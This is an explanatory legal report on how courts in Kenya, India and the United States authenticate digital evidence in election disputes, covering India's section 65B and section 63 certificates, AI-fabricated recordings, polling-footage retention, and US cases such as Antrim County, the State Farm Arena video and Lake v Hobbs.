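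In August 2026 the commission invited bids for a new election management system and for the printing of ballot papers and result forms, allAfrica reported. The law requires the technology to be in place 120 days before the vote on 10 August 2027, so by 12 April, and tested at least 60 days before the vote. The purchase soon faced legal challenges and was temporarily halted. In September a commissioner said about 120 days remained to finish buying the system and another 60 to test it, according to allAfrica. Smartmatic's contract has since expired, and the replacement tender is still in dispute, Gachane reports in *Smartmatic contract expiry puts 2027 voter registration in doubt*.

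Politicians from both sides of the earlier cases already distrust the suppliers. Kalonzo Musyoka, Odinga's running mate in 2017, opposes any return of Smartmatic. Nyarangi reports in *Rigging thunderbolt* that Rigathi Gachagua, who defended the 2022 result in court as Ruto's running mate, now accuses the commission of planning to rig the vote through a South Korean company's system.

A late purchase would leave the parties little time to learn what the new system's normal logs and files look like, which they would need to know to recognise forgeries. The carbon copies and a public archive of scanned forms do not depend on who wins the contract, provided the commission keeps both.

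## What do India's certificates for electronic records prove?

Kenya's judges looked at the disputed digital records and then compared them with paper forms and ballots. In India, a party who offers a copy of a digital file, such as a disc, a printout or a clip on a memory stick, must first file a signed certificate identifying the device it came from. Without one, the judge will usually refuse to consider the copy. The Supreme Court of India settled this rule in two election petitions. One failed because the petitioner had no certificates for his recordings, and the other succeeded although election officials refused to issue a certificate.

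The certificate identifies a person and a device and, since 2024, includes a hash. But a person can truthfully complete it for a recording of an event that never happened.

### A rule written for office computers

Parliament added section 65B to the Evidence Act of 1872 in 2000, copying most of it from an English statute of 1968. The section covers "computer output", meaning a printout or a copy. It makes the output admissible without the original if four conditions hold:

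- Someone with lawful control of the computer used it regularly for a regular activity.
- Information of the same kind regularly went into the computer in the ordinary course of that activity.
- The computer worked properly, or any fault did not affect the record.
- The output reproduces, or derives from, the information that went in.

A person in a responsible official position signs a certificate to the best of their knowledge and belief. The certificate must identify the record, explain how the computer produced it, give details of the device and deal with the four conditions.

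These conditions suit routine records. If a phone company's computer logs millions of calls a month and works properly, any one entry is probably right. The conditions are much less useful for a single recording, because a working computer stores a clip faithfully whether a microphone or an AI model produced it. England repealed its own version of the conditions in 1995, and its courts now treat computer records like other documents.

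### Anvar v Basheer: nine exhibits and no certificate

P.V. Anvar challenged P.K. Basheer's election to the Kerala state legislature, alleging a corrupt practice involving campaign songs, announcements and speeches. His evidence included nine exhibits on CD. Somebody had recorded the material on other equipment, copied it to a computer and made the CDs from that copy. Anvar had no section 65B certificate for any of them.

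Anvar might not have needed a certificate under the court's earlier approach. In 2005, in the appeals over the attack on India's parliament, two judges had accepted printed phone records under the ordinary rules on copies. In *Anvar v Basheer* (2014), three judges overruled them on that point. The Supreme Court of India's *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar versus Kailash Kushanrao Gorantyal and Ors* (2020) records that the *Anvar* judges held section 65B to be a complete code for electronic copies, so no other rule could make a copy admissible and a witness's spoken evidence could not replace the certificate. The judges feared that without such safeguards, trials would rest on records that people can easily alter. They excluded the CDs, and the part of Anvar's case that depended on them failed.

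The judges allowed one exception to the rule. If the police or the election commission had seized the CDs that the campaign played, the court could have listened to those originals without a certificate.

*Anvar* also requires the judge to check first for a proper certificate. If there is one, the judge then considers whether the recording is genuine, if necessary with an opinion from an official examiner of electronic evidence. A court can therefore exclude a genuine recording for lack of a certificate, without considering whether it is genuine. In a separate opinion in *Khotkar*, Justice V. Ramasubramanian compared the section to a border post "capable of turning away" electronic evidence without any enquiry.

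### Shafhi Mohammad: an exception for people without the device

The strict rule was hard on parties who did not control the device that held the evidence. In *Shafhi Mohammad v State of Himachal Pradesh* (2018), a criminal case, two judges held that such a party did not have to produce a certificate, and that courts could relax the requirement in the interest of justice.

The exception was attractive in election cases because election officials hold much of the useful video. But a party with an anonymous clip from a messaging app does not possess the device that recorded it either, so under *Shafhi Mohammad* the party whose clip had the least traceable source had the best claim to be excused from identifying that source. The two judges who decided *Shafhi Mohammad* also had no authority to depart from an earlier decision by three judges. In July 2019 the court referred the conflict to a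 new bench of three, which resolved it in *Khotkar*.

### Khotkar v Gorantyal: the video of the nomination office

Arjun Khotkar beat Kailash Gorantyal by 296 votes, 45,078 to 44,782, to win the Jalna seat in Maharashtra's state assembly in 2014. Gorantyal and a voter, Vijay Chaudhary, filed petitions arguing that Khotkar should not have been on the ballot because he missed the deadline for nomination papers, 3 pm on 27 September 2014. They said he offered his papers at 3.53 pm and that cameras inside and outside the returning officer's room recorded it. Gorantyal had complained the morning after the deadline, and the returning officer, Ms Mutha, had rejected his complaint the same day.

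In March 2016 the Bombay High Court ordered the election commission to produce the original recordings with "necessary certificates". Officials produced discs with a note confirming that these were the discs in their records. The note identified no device and addressed none of the four conditions. Gorantyal's side applied for a proper certificate in August 2016, and officials replied that they could not give one while the case was before the court. The petitioners asked again in July 2017 but received no certificate, and the Chief Election Commissioner did not answer their letter that August.

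The High Court found that the officials had deliberately avoided certifying the discs. It relied instead on Mutha's cross-examination, in which she accepted that her office used the cameras regularly, that nobody had complained about how they worked, and that staff collected the discs daily. The judge called this substantial compliance with section 65B, watched the video and declared Khotkar's election void.

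On appeal, the Supreme Court of India rejected that reasoning but kept the result. It held that the certificate is mandatory and that spoken evidence cannot replace it, even from the official who should have signed. It overruled *Shafhi Mohammad*, noting that a party without the device can ask the court to order whoever holds it to supply a certificate. The petitioners had done that, but the officials had still refused, so the court excused the petitioners from the requirement under an old maxim that the law does not demand the impossible.

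A party who lacks the device must therefore first ask its holder for a certificate and then ask the court to order one. Only when that order fails does the excuse apply. The judges also made the rule easier to follow in three respects:

- A party can bring in the original device without a certificate. The owner of a phone or laptop can testify that they own or operate it and that it first stored the recording.
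- A party who could not get a certificate earlier, or whose certificate was defective, can usually still supply one before the trial hearing ends.
- Any of several responsible people can sign.

If somebody certifies a printout after the phone company has deleted the data, nobody can check the printout, so the judges told companies to set aside any records seized in an investigation. At the time, Indian phone companies' licences generally required them to keep call records for only a year, a minimum that the government raised to two years in December 2021.

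The excuse in *Khotkar* is narrower than the adverse inference that Kenya's majority drew in 2017. The Indian officials had handed over the video and withheld only the certificate, so the court could excuse the missing certificate and watch the video. If they had withheld the video too, the excuse would have left the petitioners with no video to show. The excuse also doesn't help much with an anonymous leak, because a court cannot summon a person whom nobody can identify.

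The video may not have been essential. Mutha's register showed one nomination form received at 2.55 pm, followed by 26 forms, including Khotkar's, marked 3.00 pm. She admitted that the candidates had not been in front of her at 3.00 pm. Khotkar claimed to have handed her his forms at 2.20 pm, but the register had no entry for that time, and another candidate was with her between 2.15 and 2.30. The Supreme Court relied on this evidence as well as the video, so *Khotkar* is a good example of checking a recording against other records of the same event.

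The judgment came too late to affect who held the seat. The Supreme Court suspended the High Court's decision two weeks after it was made and ruled in July 2020, eight months after the assembly's five-year term ended. Khotkar had to pay each petitioner 100,000 rupees in costs.

### Section 63: two signatures and a hash

The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023 replaced the Evidence Act on 1 July 2024. Its section 63 keeps the four conditions almost word for word and extends them to phones and other communication devices. Section 65B required one person to sign the certificate. Section 63, as published on India Code, the government's statute website, requires two signatures, one from the person in charge of the device or the relevant activities and one from "an expert", whose qualifications it does not define. The certificate must accompany the record each time a party submits it for admission.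 This wording is stricter than the wording the court interpreted in *Khotkar* when it allowed late certificates.

The form for the certificate is at the end of the Act. The party fills in Part A and the expert fills in Part B.

| What the signatory states | Part A (party) | Part B (expert) |
|---|---|---|
| The type of device or source, its make, model and colour, and its serial or other identifying number | Yes | Yes |
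| That the signatory owns, maintains, manages or operates it | Yes | No |
| That it was in regular use under lawful control, and worked properly or had no fault that affected the record | Yes | No |
| The hash of the record and the method used to compute it | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what made the recording, when and where | No | No |
| Whether anyone generated or edited the content before it reached the device | No | No |

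Both signatories must attach a hash report. If the hashes match, two people have sworn to the same file.

The form offers SHA-1, SHA-256, MD5 or another "legally acceptable standard". MD5 and SHA-1 are poor choices. Researchers have shown how to construct two different files that share an MD5 code, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1. A dishonest party could prepare such a pair, have one file certified and later swap in the other. Making a file that matches the code of someone else's recording is far harder, so the danger comes mainly from the party who supplies the file. Nobody has found a way to do either with SHA-256, and courts would lose nothing by insisting on it.

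Section 57 of the new Act may also weaken the exception for originals, because it treats a digital record from "proper custody" as an original "unless it is disputed". In an election petition, the other side will almost always dispute a damaging recording. On one reading, a denial alone would require the phone's owner to find an expert and complete the form. A court could avoid this by following *Khotkar* and accepting the phone itself with its owner's evidence.

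Kenya's section 106B follows the older Indian text. It requires one signature from someone responsible for the device or the relevant activity. It does not require an expert or a hash. American federal courts accept comparable certificates for machine-made records.

### A true certificate for a false clip

In the invented case of the returning officer's voice, nobody would produce the phone that made the forty-second recording. In a version set in an Indian state election, a forger makes the clip on a laptop with a voice-cloning service and sends it through a messaging app to a campaign worker, who does not know it is fake. The worker's phone saves the file, and the losing candidate wants to use it in a petition.

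The worker fills in Part A, ticking "Mobile" and entering the phone's make, model, colour, serial number and IMEI, the number that identifies a handset to mobile networks. They state that they own the phone, use it regularly and have had no trouble with it, and that it receives this kind of information in the ordinary course, since colleagues send them clips every day. They compute the file's SHA-256 hash and write it down. An expert connects the phone, copies the file, gets the same hash and signs Part B. Months later a court official computes the hash again, and it matches.

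Every statement on the certificate is true, even though the officer never said the words in the recording. Neither signatory has lied, so nobody can be prosecuted for a false certificate. The hash makes the fake harder to challenge, because it shows that the file has not changed since it was hashed.

Reddy (2026), in *When Seeing is no Longer Believing*, gives a similar example. A forger puts an innocent person's face on genuine security footage and saves the result to a new device. A truthful certificate for that device would cover the fabricated video. Reddy concludes that the law authenticates the carrier of a record but not its content, and Dubey (2026), in *When Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, interprets section 63 the same way.

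The officer's lawyer could object that one clip arriving on one phone is not the regular activity that section 63 requires. This has some force, since the conditions come from a law about office computers. But accepting the objection would also exclude most genuine phone recordings, including one made by a clerk who was in the room. A better response is to ask the worker how the clip got onto the phone. The form does not require this information, but it could include an extra line for stating whether the device recorded the material or received it from elsewhere. Here the worker would have to admit that the phone received the clip, and the court could then ask for the sender.

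### What the certificate does catch

The hash reveals any alteration made after certification, such as trimming the clip, boosting the sound or removing a sentence. It also protects the opponent, whose expert can be sure of examining the same file that the judge will hear.

The form also reveals when nobody will identify a record's source. In Kenya in 2017 the election commission offered login records on a hard disk but would not disclose where they had come from. Part A would have required someone to name the machine, give its serial number and accept responsibility for it. The supposed server logs in the 2022 case would have been hard to certify for the same reason, because nobody on the petitioners' side had charge of the commission's server. A party can try to get round this by certifying the device that received the file, as the campaign worker did, but the certificate then shows that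 the source is a campaign worker's phone and not an election server, and a judge can give the file little weight.

The certificate is most useful when the named device made the record itself, as part of a routine, and the signatory gains nothing from it. The cameras in the Jalna nomination office fit that description well. They ran every day, and according to the High Court, the officials in charge of them had favoured the candidate whom the video damaged. An honest certificate from those officials would have been strong evidence that the discs were what they seemed to be. A hash computed on the day of recording would have been stronger evidence, because it would also have revealed any changes made during the discs' years in official storage. Signed provenance records offer similar protection from the moment of recording, when the signature is added. India's 2026 rules on labelling AI-generated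 media do not change the section 63 certificate.

### Why corrupt-practice charges need near-criminal proof

A certificate only makes a recording admissible. The standard of proof then depends on the charge, and it is highest for the charges that rely most on recordings. These are charges of corrupt practice, which under Indian election law include bribery, undue influence, appeals for votes on religious or caste grounds, and knowingly false statements about a rival's character. Most of these are committed through words, so the evidence is often a speech or a conversation.

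Indian courts call charges of corrupt practice quasi-criminal and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, although an election petition is a civil case. They do so because judges are reluctant to overturn the voters' choice and penalise people on evidence that meets only the ordinary civil standard. If the court finds a corrupt practice, it must name the people responsible as well as voiding the winner's election. Those named may include people who were not parties to the petition, and the authorities can disqualify them from standing or voting for up to six years. Several corrupt practices are also crimes.

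Courts applied this caution to recordings long before AI. In *Tukaram Dighole v Manikrao Kokate*, a 2010 case about an election speech on cassette, the judges said that recordings need more stringent proof of authenticity than other documents. They held that even a cassette copy certified by the election commission was not conclusive proof that the speech on it was real.

The high standard makes a false denial more effective. If a judge thinks a certified clip is probably real but cannot rule out a good fake, the petitioner has met the ordinary civil standard but still loses on a corrupt-practice charge. The certificate does not remove that doubt. The petitioner needs a witness who heard the words, the phone that recorded them, or records that only a real conversation would have left. They must also show that the winner, the winner's election agent, or someone acting with the consent of either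 was responsible. The petitioners in *Khotkar* did not have to meet these requirements because accepting late nomination papers is not a corrupt practice. They also did not have to prove separately that accepting the papers affected the result, since a candidate who should not have been on the ballot could not have won.

### Who can see polling-station video, and for how long

Indian election officials routinely film much of the voting and counting, and their recordings have a known source. Petitioners have little time to secure them. According to Hindustan Times' *Karnataka 2023 recount case* (2026), officials now keep most footage for 45 days and do not let the public see it, under rules that have tightened since December 2024. The report appeared in October 2026, after the Supreme Court criticised the election authorities over counting footage from Sringeri, a constituency in Karnataka.

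The first change came after a High Court ordered the commission in December 2024 to give a lawyer election records from Haryana, including video. Within two weeks the government amended the election rules so that the public could inspect only the papers those rules list, which do not include video. On 30 May 2025 the commission wrote to state election officers that they could destroy footage 45 days after the result unless someone had filed a petition. Its earlier instructions had set retention periods of three months to a year, depending on the stage of the election.

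In its letter, the commission blamed non-candidates for posting selective clips out of context to spread misinformation. Officials added that a party could use the footage to intimidate people, because it shows who came to vote and who stayed away. They also warned that somebody could use AI to turn real footage into false stories. The 45 days match the time limit for filing a petition, and the commission argues that nobody can use the video in court after that.

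Rahul Gandhi, leader of the opposition in the lower house of parliament, accused the commission of destroying evidence. Another senior member of his Congress party challenged the 2024 amendment in the Supreme Court. Critics also object that the public cannot check an election without access to its records.

The commission has a reasonable case for restricting access to the footage, because a full day's recording from a village polling station would let a local party boss see which families did not turn up. Its case for limiting how long footage is kept is much weaker, because officials can keep a recording without showing it to anyone. The risk of AI manipulation is a reason to keep the footage, since the untouched original is the best means of exposing a manipulated version. Officials could compute a SHA-256 hash of each recording when the polls close, publish the hashes and keep the video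 locked away, which would reveal nothing about any voter.

A petitioner can file on the last day allowed, which is also the day the footage is due for deletion, and the officials who hold it may not hear about the petition until later. Phone companies, by comparison, must keep call records for at least two years. Once officials delete the original footage, nobody can certify the recorder it came from, and a court may have only a clip on somebody's phone.

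### The 2026 petitions in Tamil Nadu

The limits on access matter more because Indian courts dismiss many petitions before hearing evidence. A petition must set out the material facts, and the winner can ask the High Court to strike out vague passages or reject the whole petition. A petitioner who suspects that something happened at a polling station, but has not seen the video, may be unable to describe it precisely enough to avoid dismissal.

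Tamil Nadu's 2026 state election produced several such applications. The state voted on 23 April and declared the results on 4 May, so petitioners had until about 18 June. Three autumn rulings concerned what winners had disclosed or how officials had handled nominations, and none of the three disputes, as the judges set them out, concerned a video, a section 63 certificate or a claim of AI fabrication:

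- In the Madras High Court's *C.Joseph Vijay vs S.Dinesh* (2026), a voter accused Vijay, the film actor who founded the TVK party, of concealing and misdescribing property in his nomination affidavit. The voter relied on registered deeds and other records from the state's registration department.
- In the Madras High Court's *Udhayanidhi Stalin vs P.Milany* (2026), the petition attacked the winner's affidavit and the rejection of another person's nomination. The winner replied that the petition was vague and had arrived on the forty-sixth day, one day late.
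- In the Madras High Court's *Leemarose Martin vs T.Parivallal* (2026), the petitioner said that the winner had declared interests in 181 companies but left out seven more. He attached screenshots from a government database of companies.

The Madras High Court's *E.V.Velu vs Arul Arumugam* (2026) arose from a closer race, which Velu won by 2,455 votes. He asked the judge to strike out almost all of the petition, including all 32 grounds, or to reject it altogether. At that stage a court considers what a petition alleges and does not test whether any recording is genuine.

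The Supreme Court of India's *V. Pon. Paneerselvam vs S. Regupathy* (2026) dealt with an even earlier obstacle, whether the law required the petitioner to present the petition at the court office in person. The High Court had dismissed the petition because the petitioner's lawyer had presented it instead.

Of these petitions, the Lalgudi case, *Martin v Parivallal*, comes closest to raising the issue of certificates, because it involves screenshots of a company register. Anyone could fake such a screenshot in a minute, and a truthful section 63 certificate would show only which computer it came from. But the court can ask the ministry that runs the database for the seven entries, so it does not need to rely on the screenshots.

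## How have American courts tested digital evidence in election contests?

American courts admit most items that might be genuine and then decide how much weight to give each one. They do not require a certificate before considering a digital copy.

In federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what they claim it is. The judge does not have to believe the claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that similar words in Rule 104(b) require only that a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The UNC School of Government's guide to North Carolina's version of Rule 901 calls the burden "very low".

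*Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* lists ways to meet the test, starting with a witness who knows what the item is. A witness can also identify a voice they know. In the invented case of the returning officer's clip, a judge would probably admit it if a colleague who had often spoken to the officer identified the voice, even though a good voice clone would fool the colleague too.

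The rule tests the proponent's claim about the item, and *What Authentication Requires* (Johnson, 2025) defends a reading in which the proponent may choose that claim. The losing candidate could offer the clip as just the file that circulated two days after the vote, which would be true even if the clip were fake. But this would prove only that people had heard it. To use the clip against the officer, the candidate has to claim that the officer spoke the words.

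Since December 2017, a party offering digital evidence has been able to authenticate it with a certificate instead of bringing a witness to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that a machine generates, such as a server log, and a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually states that the copy's hash matches the original's. The party must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the material. Like India's certificate, neither type of certificate rules out a fabricated original, and the opponent can still argue that a log is incomplete.

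Rule 702 sets a stricter test for experts. The proponent must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. Many judges had treated these requirements as affecting only how much weight to give the testimony, and so let weak experts testify. A 2023 amendment therefore made explicit that the proponent must show the judge that it is more likely than not that each requirement is met.

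A court may admit a clip because a reasonable juror could find it genuine, but an expert who would testify that it is fake must first persuade the judge that their method works. Draft rules on deepfakes (Rule 901(c)) and AI output (Rule 707) were still under study in May 2026.

### State law governs most contests

Most election contests concern state or local offices, and state courts hear them under state statutes. According to Election Law Manual's *Election Contests* (2022), they usually follow the count and any recount. The law favors settling problems before the vote, but some arise too late. For seats in Congress, its members may have the final say, as Miller notes in *Who has the final say in contested elections?* (2026).

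Some states take longer than Arizona to resolve election contests. North Carolina's contest over a supreme court seat ran so long that Justice Allison Riggs kept serving under a holdover rule, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *How State Supreme Courts Can Prevent Prolonged Election Contests*.

States have their own rules of evidence, though many copy the federal ones, and Arizona's Rule 901(a) uses the same wording as the federal rule. To win the case, however, an Arizona challenger must prove each element of the claim by "clear and convincing evidence", meaning that each is highly probable. The court also initially presumes that officials acted in good faith, and it treats the official returns as proof of the votes until someone shows otherwise. In Kenya in 2017, by contrast, the election commission's custody of the records helped to shift the evidential burden onto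 the commission.

### Antrim County: two experts and one hard drive

Early on 4 November 2020, Antrim County, Michigan, published unofficial results that put Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump by 7,769 votes to 4,509. Trump had in fact won the county by 9,748 to 5,960. State officials asked J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, to find out what had gone wrong.

Halderman (2021), in *Analysis of the Antrim County, Michigan November 2020 Election Incident*, traced the error to October, when the county changed three ballot designs to correct local races. The Dominion voting system numbers every choice on every ballot, and the changes altered those numbers in most precincts. Staff put the new numbering on the county's computer but updated the scanners' memory cards in only one township. On election night the computer read old numbers against the new list and credited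 votes to the wrong candidates. Staff then typed in the correct figures from the scanners' printed totals but forgot to delete some of the bad data, so the next day's results were wrong too.

A resident, William Bailey, sued over a much smaller matter, a proposal to allow a marijuana shop in the village of Central Lake. The vote had tied at 262 each, which meant defeat, but the proposal passed by one vote when staff rescanned the ballots. Bailey alleged that the rescan had left out three damaged ballots. In December 2020 a judge let Bailey's side take forensic images of the county's equipment, the Associated Press (2020) reported.

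Russell Ramsland of Allied Security Operations Group, a private security firm, examined the images for Bailey. In a report dated 13 December, a week after the firm copied the hard drive, he concluded that Dominion had designed its system to create errors so that operators could change votes in bulk. The next day, Molly Michael emailed the report from the White House to the deputy attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with a list of talking points (Michael, *From POTUS*, 2020).

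Halderman appears to have worked from the same copy of the hard drive, and read it very differently:

| Ramsland's claim | Halderman's finding |
|---|---|
| 10,667 of 15,676 entries in a scanner log were errors, a rate of 68.05% | The entries are lines of text. One ballot can produce two lines or dozens, and many of the warnings are harmless |
| The scanner "reversed" 1,222 of 1,491 ballots and sent them to staff who could alter the votes | The scanner pushed badly fed ballots back out, as a vending machine returns a banknote |
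| Somebody had removed the records of altered votes | The county had never bought the software for reviewing votes on screen, so it had no such records |
| An intruder tried to "zero out" the results | The log entry contained a zero in curly brackets, a placeholder where the program should have inserted some text |
| Security logs from before late on 4 November were missing, with no reasonable explanation | The log had a size limit and discarded its oldest entries when it was full |

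Ramsland compared the 68.05% with a permitted error rate of one ballot in 250,000, but that rate applies to ballots, not to lines in a log. (The report also gave the rate as 0.0008%, when one in 250,000 is 0.0004%.) The White House talking points included the stronger claim that 68% of the votes had been "switched".

Nobody needed to dispute the authenticity of the hard drive. Halderman published a SHA-256 hash for the copy of the drive and for each of the 18 scanner cards, so other experts could confirm that they had the same files. A certificate under a rule like 902(14) could easily have authenticated the files, but it would not have established which expert had interpreted them correctly.

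Ramsland got some things right. Halderman agreed that the county's computer had gone at least two years without security updates, and that staff shared an account that could edit log files and the election database. Halderman used this weakness to get past the software's passwords and run tests. A clean log therefore could not prove that the count was honest, as with Kenya's results server in 2022.

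The paper ballots were much better evidence. On 17 December, four days after the date on Ramsland's report, state officials counted every presidential vote in the county by hand. Biden lost one vote and Trump gained 12, which left Trump ahead by 9,760 to 5,959. Halderman's full explanation took until 26 March 2021. It accounted for each wrong total and showed what to fix, and a later version, *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident*, won an award at a computer security conference. But a court with two or three weeks to decide could have relied on the hand count without waiting for Halderman's explanation.

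No court decided which of the two experts was right. The trial judge dismissed Bailey's claims as moot in May 2021 and held that Michigan law gave him no right to the audit he wanted, according to Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer. The appeal judges agreed in April 2022. Michigan Public's *Court of Appeals tosses challenge to Antrim County election results* (2022) quotes their finding that Bailey had "merely raised a series of questions about the election". The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in *Bailey v. Antrim County* (2022). If the case had gone to trial, Ramsland's report would probably have been hard to admit under a test like Rule 702, because he treated lines in a log as ballots.

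Bailey's original complaint had merit, however. Halderman reconstructed the three ballots missing from the second scan and found a vote against the marijuana shop on one of them. If staff left that ballot out by mistake, the true result was a tie and the proposal should have failed. The equipment did hold evidence of a wrong result, in a village contest with 524 votes in the first count.

### State Farm Arena: a genuine video with a false description

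On 3 December 2020 Rudy Giuliani's legal team, acting for Trump, showed Georgia state senators about 90 seconds of security footage from State Farm Arena in Atlanta, where Fulton County was counting postal votes. Giuliani said election workers had sent observers and journalists away by pretending the count was over, and had then pulled "suitcases" of illegal ballots from under a table. He also accused them of scanning the same ballots several times. Trump's campaign used the footage in advertisements that urged people to ring their legislators and demand they overturn Biden's victory, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

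The footage was genuine, and an employee who ran the arena's cameras could easily have authenticated it under Rule 901(a) as a recording of that room on that night. But Giuliani's account of what the people in it were doing was false, and the authentication test would not have assessed that account.

Investigators from the FBI, the Georgia Bureau of Investigation and the Georgia Secretary of State's office watched the whole unedited recording. Humes (2023), in *Report of Investigation*, sets out what it showed on election night:

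| Time | What the camera recorded |
|---|---|
| 10.29 pm | Ruby Freeman, a temporary worker, puts a ballot box under a table while journalists are in the room |
| 10.34 pm | Most of the staff leave |
| 10.46 pm | Journalists and observers leave, with some staff still there |
| 10.49 pm | Ralph Jones, a senior election official, arrives |
| 10.52 pm | The remaining staff begin to pack up |
| 10.58 pm | Jones takes a phone call |
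| 11.03 pm | Staff pull the boxes back out and start scanning |

The recording therefore shows that the "suitcases" were ordinary ballot boxes, one of which a worker had put under the table in front of the press. The silent video could not show why the staff took the boxes out again, so teams from the three agencies interviewed the workers separately and at the same time, which made it harder for them to coordinate their accounts. The workers said that they had sealed the boxes for the night, and that the county's elections director, Richard Barron, had then told Jones by phone to keep scanning. Barron later said this call was at about 10.30, but the camera recorded Jones on the phone at 10.58, after arriving, which matched Jones's account.

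The observers had some cause for complaint. Two Republican poll watchers told investigators that nobody had ordered them to leave, but that a worker had shouted that everyone was stopping for the night. They believed this and left, and scanning resumed 17 minutes later without them. That was poor practice in a close election, but it is not evidence of illegal ballots.

The video could not show whether somebody scanned a batch twice, since one stack of paper looks much like another. Counting the paper ballots could reveal a double scan, because the machines would have recorded more votes than there were ballots. Georgia's counties counted every ballot by hand about a week after the election, and the Trump campaign then asked for a machine recount. Humes found that neither count produced discrepancies suggesting fraudulent ballots.

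Investigators also looked into an Instagram post in which Freeman seemed to confess to rigging the count. Georgia agents obtained a warrant for the account's records and traced the account to somebody else. The account holder told the FBI that the account was a parody and that another user had written the post and then renamed their own account after Freeman. Humes's findings are less careful and treat the account holder as the source of the post. In either version, a forger needed only Freeman's name to make a convincing screenshot, and agents needed the company's records to disprove it.

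Gabriel Sterling, a Georgia election official, rebutted Giuliani's account the day after the senators saw the clip, according to The Week's *Georgia's top election investigator debunks a vote fraud conspiracy*. The official case took two and a half years to close. The Georgia Secretary of State's *State Election Board Clears Fulton County “Ballot Suitcase” Investigation* (2023) announced in June 2023 that the board had dismissed the case against Freeman and her daughter, Wandrea Moss, who had supervised the count. In December 2023 a federal jury ordered Giuliani to pay the two women about $148 million for defamation. Election Oversight Group's *Fulton County 2020 General Election* (2026), a private report addressed to the same board, still includes allegations about the arena.

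A judge can deal with this kind of evidence more quickly than the public can, by ordering whoever holds the full recording to produce it, but only if that recording still exists. Under the Indian rule that lets officials destroy footage after 45 days, only the short clip might have survived.

### Lake v Hobbs: experts without a number

Kari Lake lost the 2022 election for governor of Arizona to Katie Hobbs by 17,117 votes and filed a contest. Judge Peter Thompson let two of her claims go to trial. One was that somebody had deliberately caused the ballot printer faults that disrupted voting in Maricopa County, the state's largest. The other was that the county had broken its own chain-of-custody rules for ballots. The trial lasted two days, and Thompson ruled two days later, on December 24.

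According to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Under Advisement Ruling* (2022), Lake had to prove for each claim, by clear and convincing evidence, that the misconduct was intentional, that an officer taking part in the canvass committed it, that the officer meant to change the result, and that the result did change.

Lake's main technical expert was Clay Parikh, a cybersecurity specialist who had inspected a sample of the paper ballots. He found ballots with a 19-inch image printed on 20-inch paper, which the scanners could not read. In his opinion, somebody must have done this deliberately, by either overriding the file on its way to the printer or changing the ballot's master design.

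Thompson accepted Parikh's expertise but not his conclusion. If somebody had changed a master design, every ballot printed from it should have come out wrong, but not every ballot did. Lake had also called David Betencourt, a temporary technician who had repaired the printers on election day. He said technicians had fixed them by cleaning parts, letting the machines warm up and adjusting settings, and that shaking the toner cartridge worked best, which should not have helped if an altered file had caused the problem.

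Parikh's evidence also undermined the claim that the faults had changed the result. Parikh agreed that a voter whose ballot would not scan could put it in a separate compartment of the machine, and that a board with members from both parties would copy it onto a readable ballot for counting. Because the marks were still on the paper and officials could count them, the court did not have to settle whether a bad setting was an accident or sabotage to know what happened to those votes.

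Paper ballots could not show how many people had given up and gone home without voting. Lake relied on Richard Baris, a pollster, who argued from a drop in responses to an exit poll that the faults had kept enough voters away to cost Lake the election. Baris estimated that without the faults, between 25,000 and 40,000 more people would have voted on election day, with a result between a 2,000-vote win for Hobbs and a 4,000-vote win for Lake. Baris also admitted that nobody could give a specific number. Thompson answered that Arizona had never set aside an election because of a statistical estimate, and that an estimate under which the actual winner might still have won was plainly not enough.

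Lake called Heather Honey, a supply-chain auditor, to testify about the chain of custody. She said the county had not produced delivery forms for ballots left in drop boxes on election day, although she accepted that the forms existed. She also described a contractor's employee who said that colleagues had slipped about 50 relatives' ballots into the count. Even if this was true, 50 ballots could not have changed the result, because Lake had lost by 17,117 votes.

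For the defence, the ruling relies on three county officials, Ray Valenzuela, Scott Jarrett and Stephen Richer, and names no outside expert. They testified that staff had followed the county's procedures as far as they knew, and that the county had not allowed the contractor's employees to add ballots. In Thompson's view, Lake had to prove misconduct, and the county did not have to prove that its process was reasonable. Every witness on both sides denied having personal knowledge of misconduct.

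Kenya's judges drew an adverse inference when the election commission withheld records in 2017, but Thompson drew none from the missing forms. The Kenyan commission had defied a court order, while Maricopa County had only failed to answer a public records request in time. Even so, the Arizona rules favour whoever holds the records. The presumption of good faith, the high standard of proof and a trial within weeks leave challengers little chance of success unless they already have the documents.

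The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the ruling in February 2023 in *Lake v. Hobbs*. The state's Supreme Court then sent one further claim back to Thompson, that the county had not properly checked signatures on postal votes. Thompson rejected it in May after a three-day hearing. According to Democracy Docket's *Arizona Judge Issues Final Blow to Kari Lake’s Six-Month Election Contest*, one of Lake's own witnesses, a former signature reviewer, described the work in enough detail to convince Thompson that reviewers had done it.

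In its final judgment, the Maricopa County Superior Court (2023) found that Lake had not proved the claim even to the ordinary civil standard. It made no separate finding on whether anyone had meant to change the result. The claim therefore failed because Lake lacked evidence of misconduct and of how many votes it had affected, not because of the high standard of proof or the requirement of intent.

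### Contests after the November 2026 midterms

By early December 2026, press reports had described no contest over the 3 November elections in which a party alleged that evidence was made with AI. Such a contest may exist, since local cases get little coverage, and others may follow because some states still allow filings. Idaho's deadline is about 14 December, according to the Secretary of State's *Election Disputes*. In October, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) described threats that concerned campaign advertisements.

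*Georgia Republicans lost the state House in the midterms* (Knutson, 2026) reports two contests in Georgia that rely on older kinds of proof. Soo Hong, a Republican state representative who lost by 35 votes, alleges that at least 93 people voted in a district they had left. A court can check this claim against registration records and proof of address.

The other contest depends on whether a signature is genuine. Holly Kesler, a conservative activist, wants a court to disqualify David Dillie, a Democrat who won a state House seat by 818 votes. Kesler argues that a ballot cast in Dillie's name in Nevada in June shows he did not meet the residency requirement. Dillie says the ballot was fraudulent and that he knew nothing about it. Four days before the election, a court accepted his account when it rejected a similar case brought by Georgia's Secretary of State.

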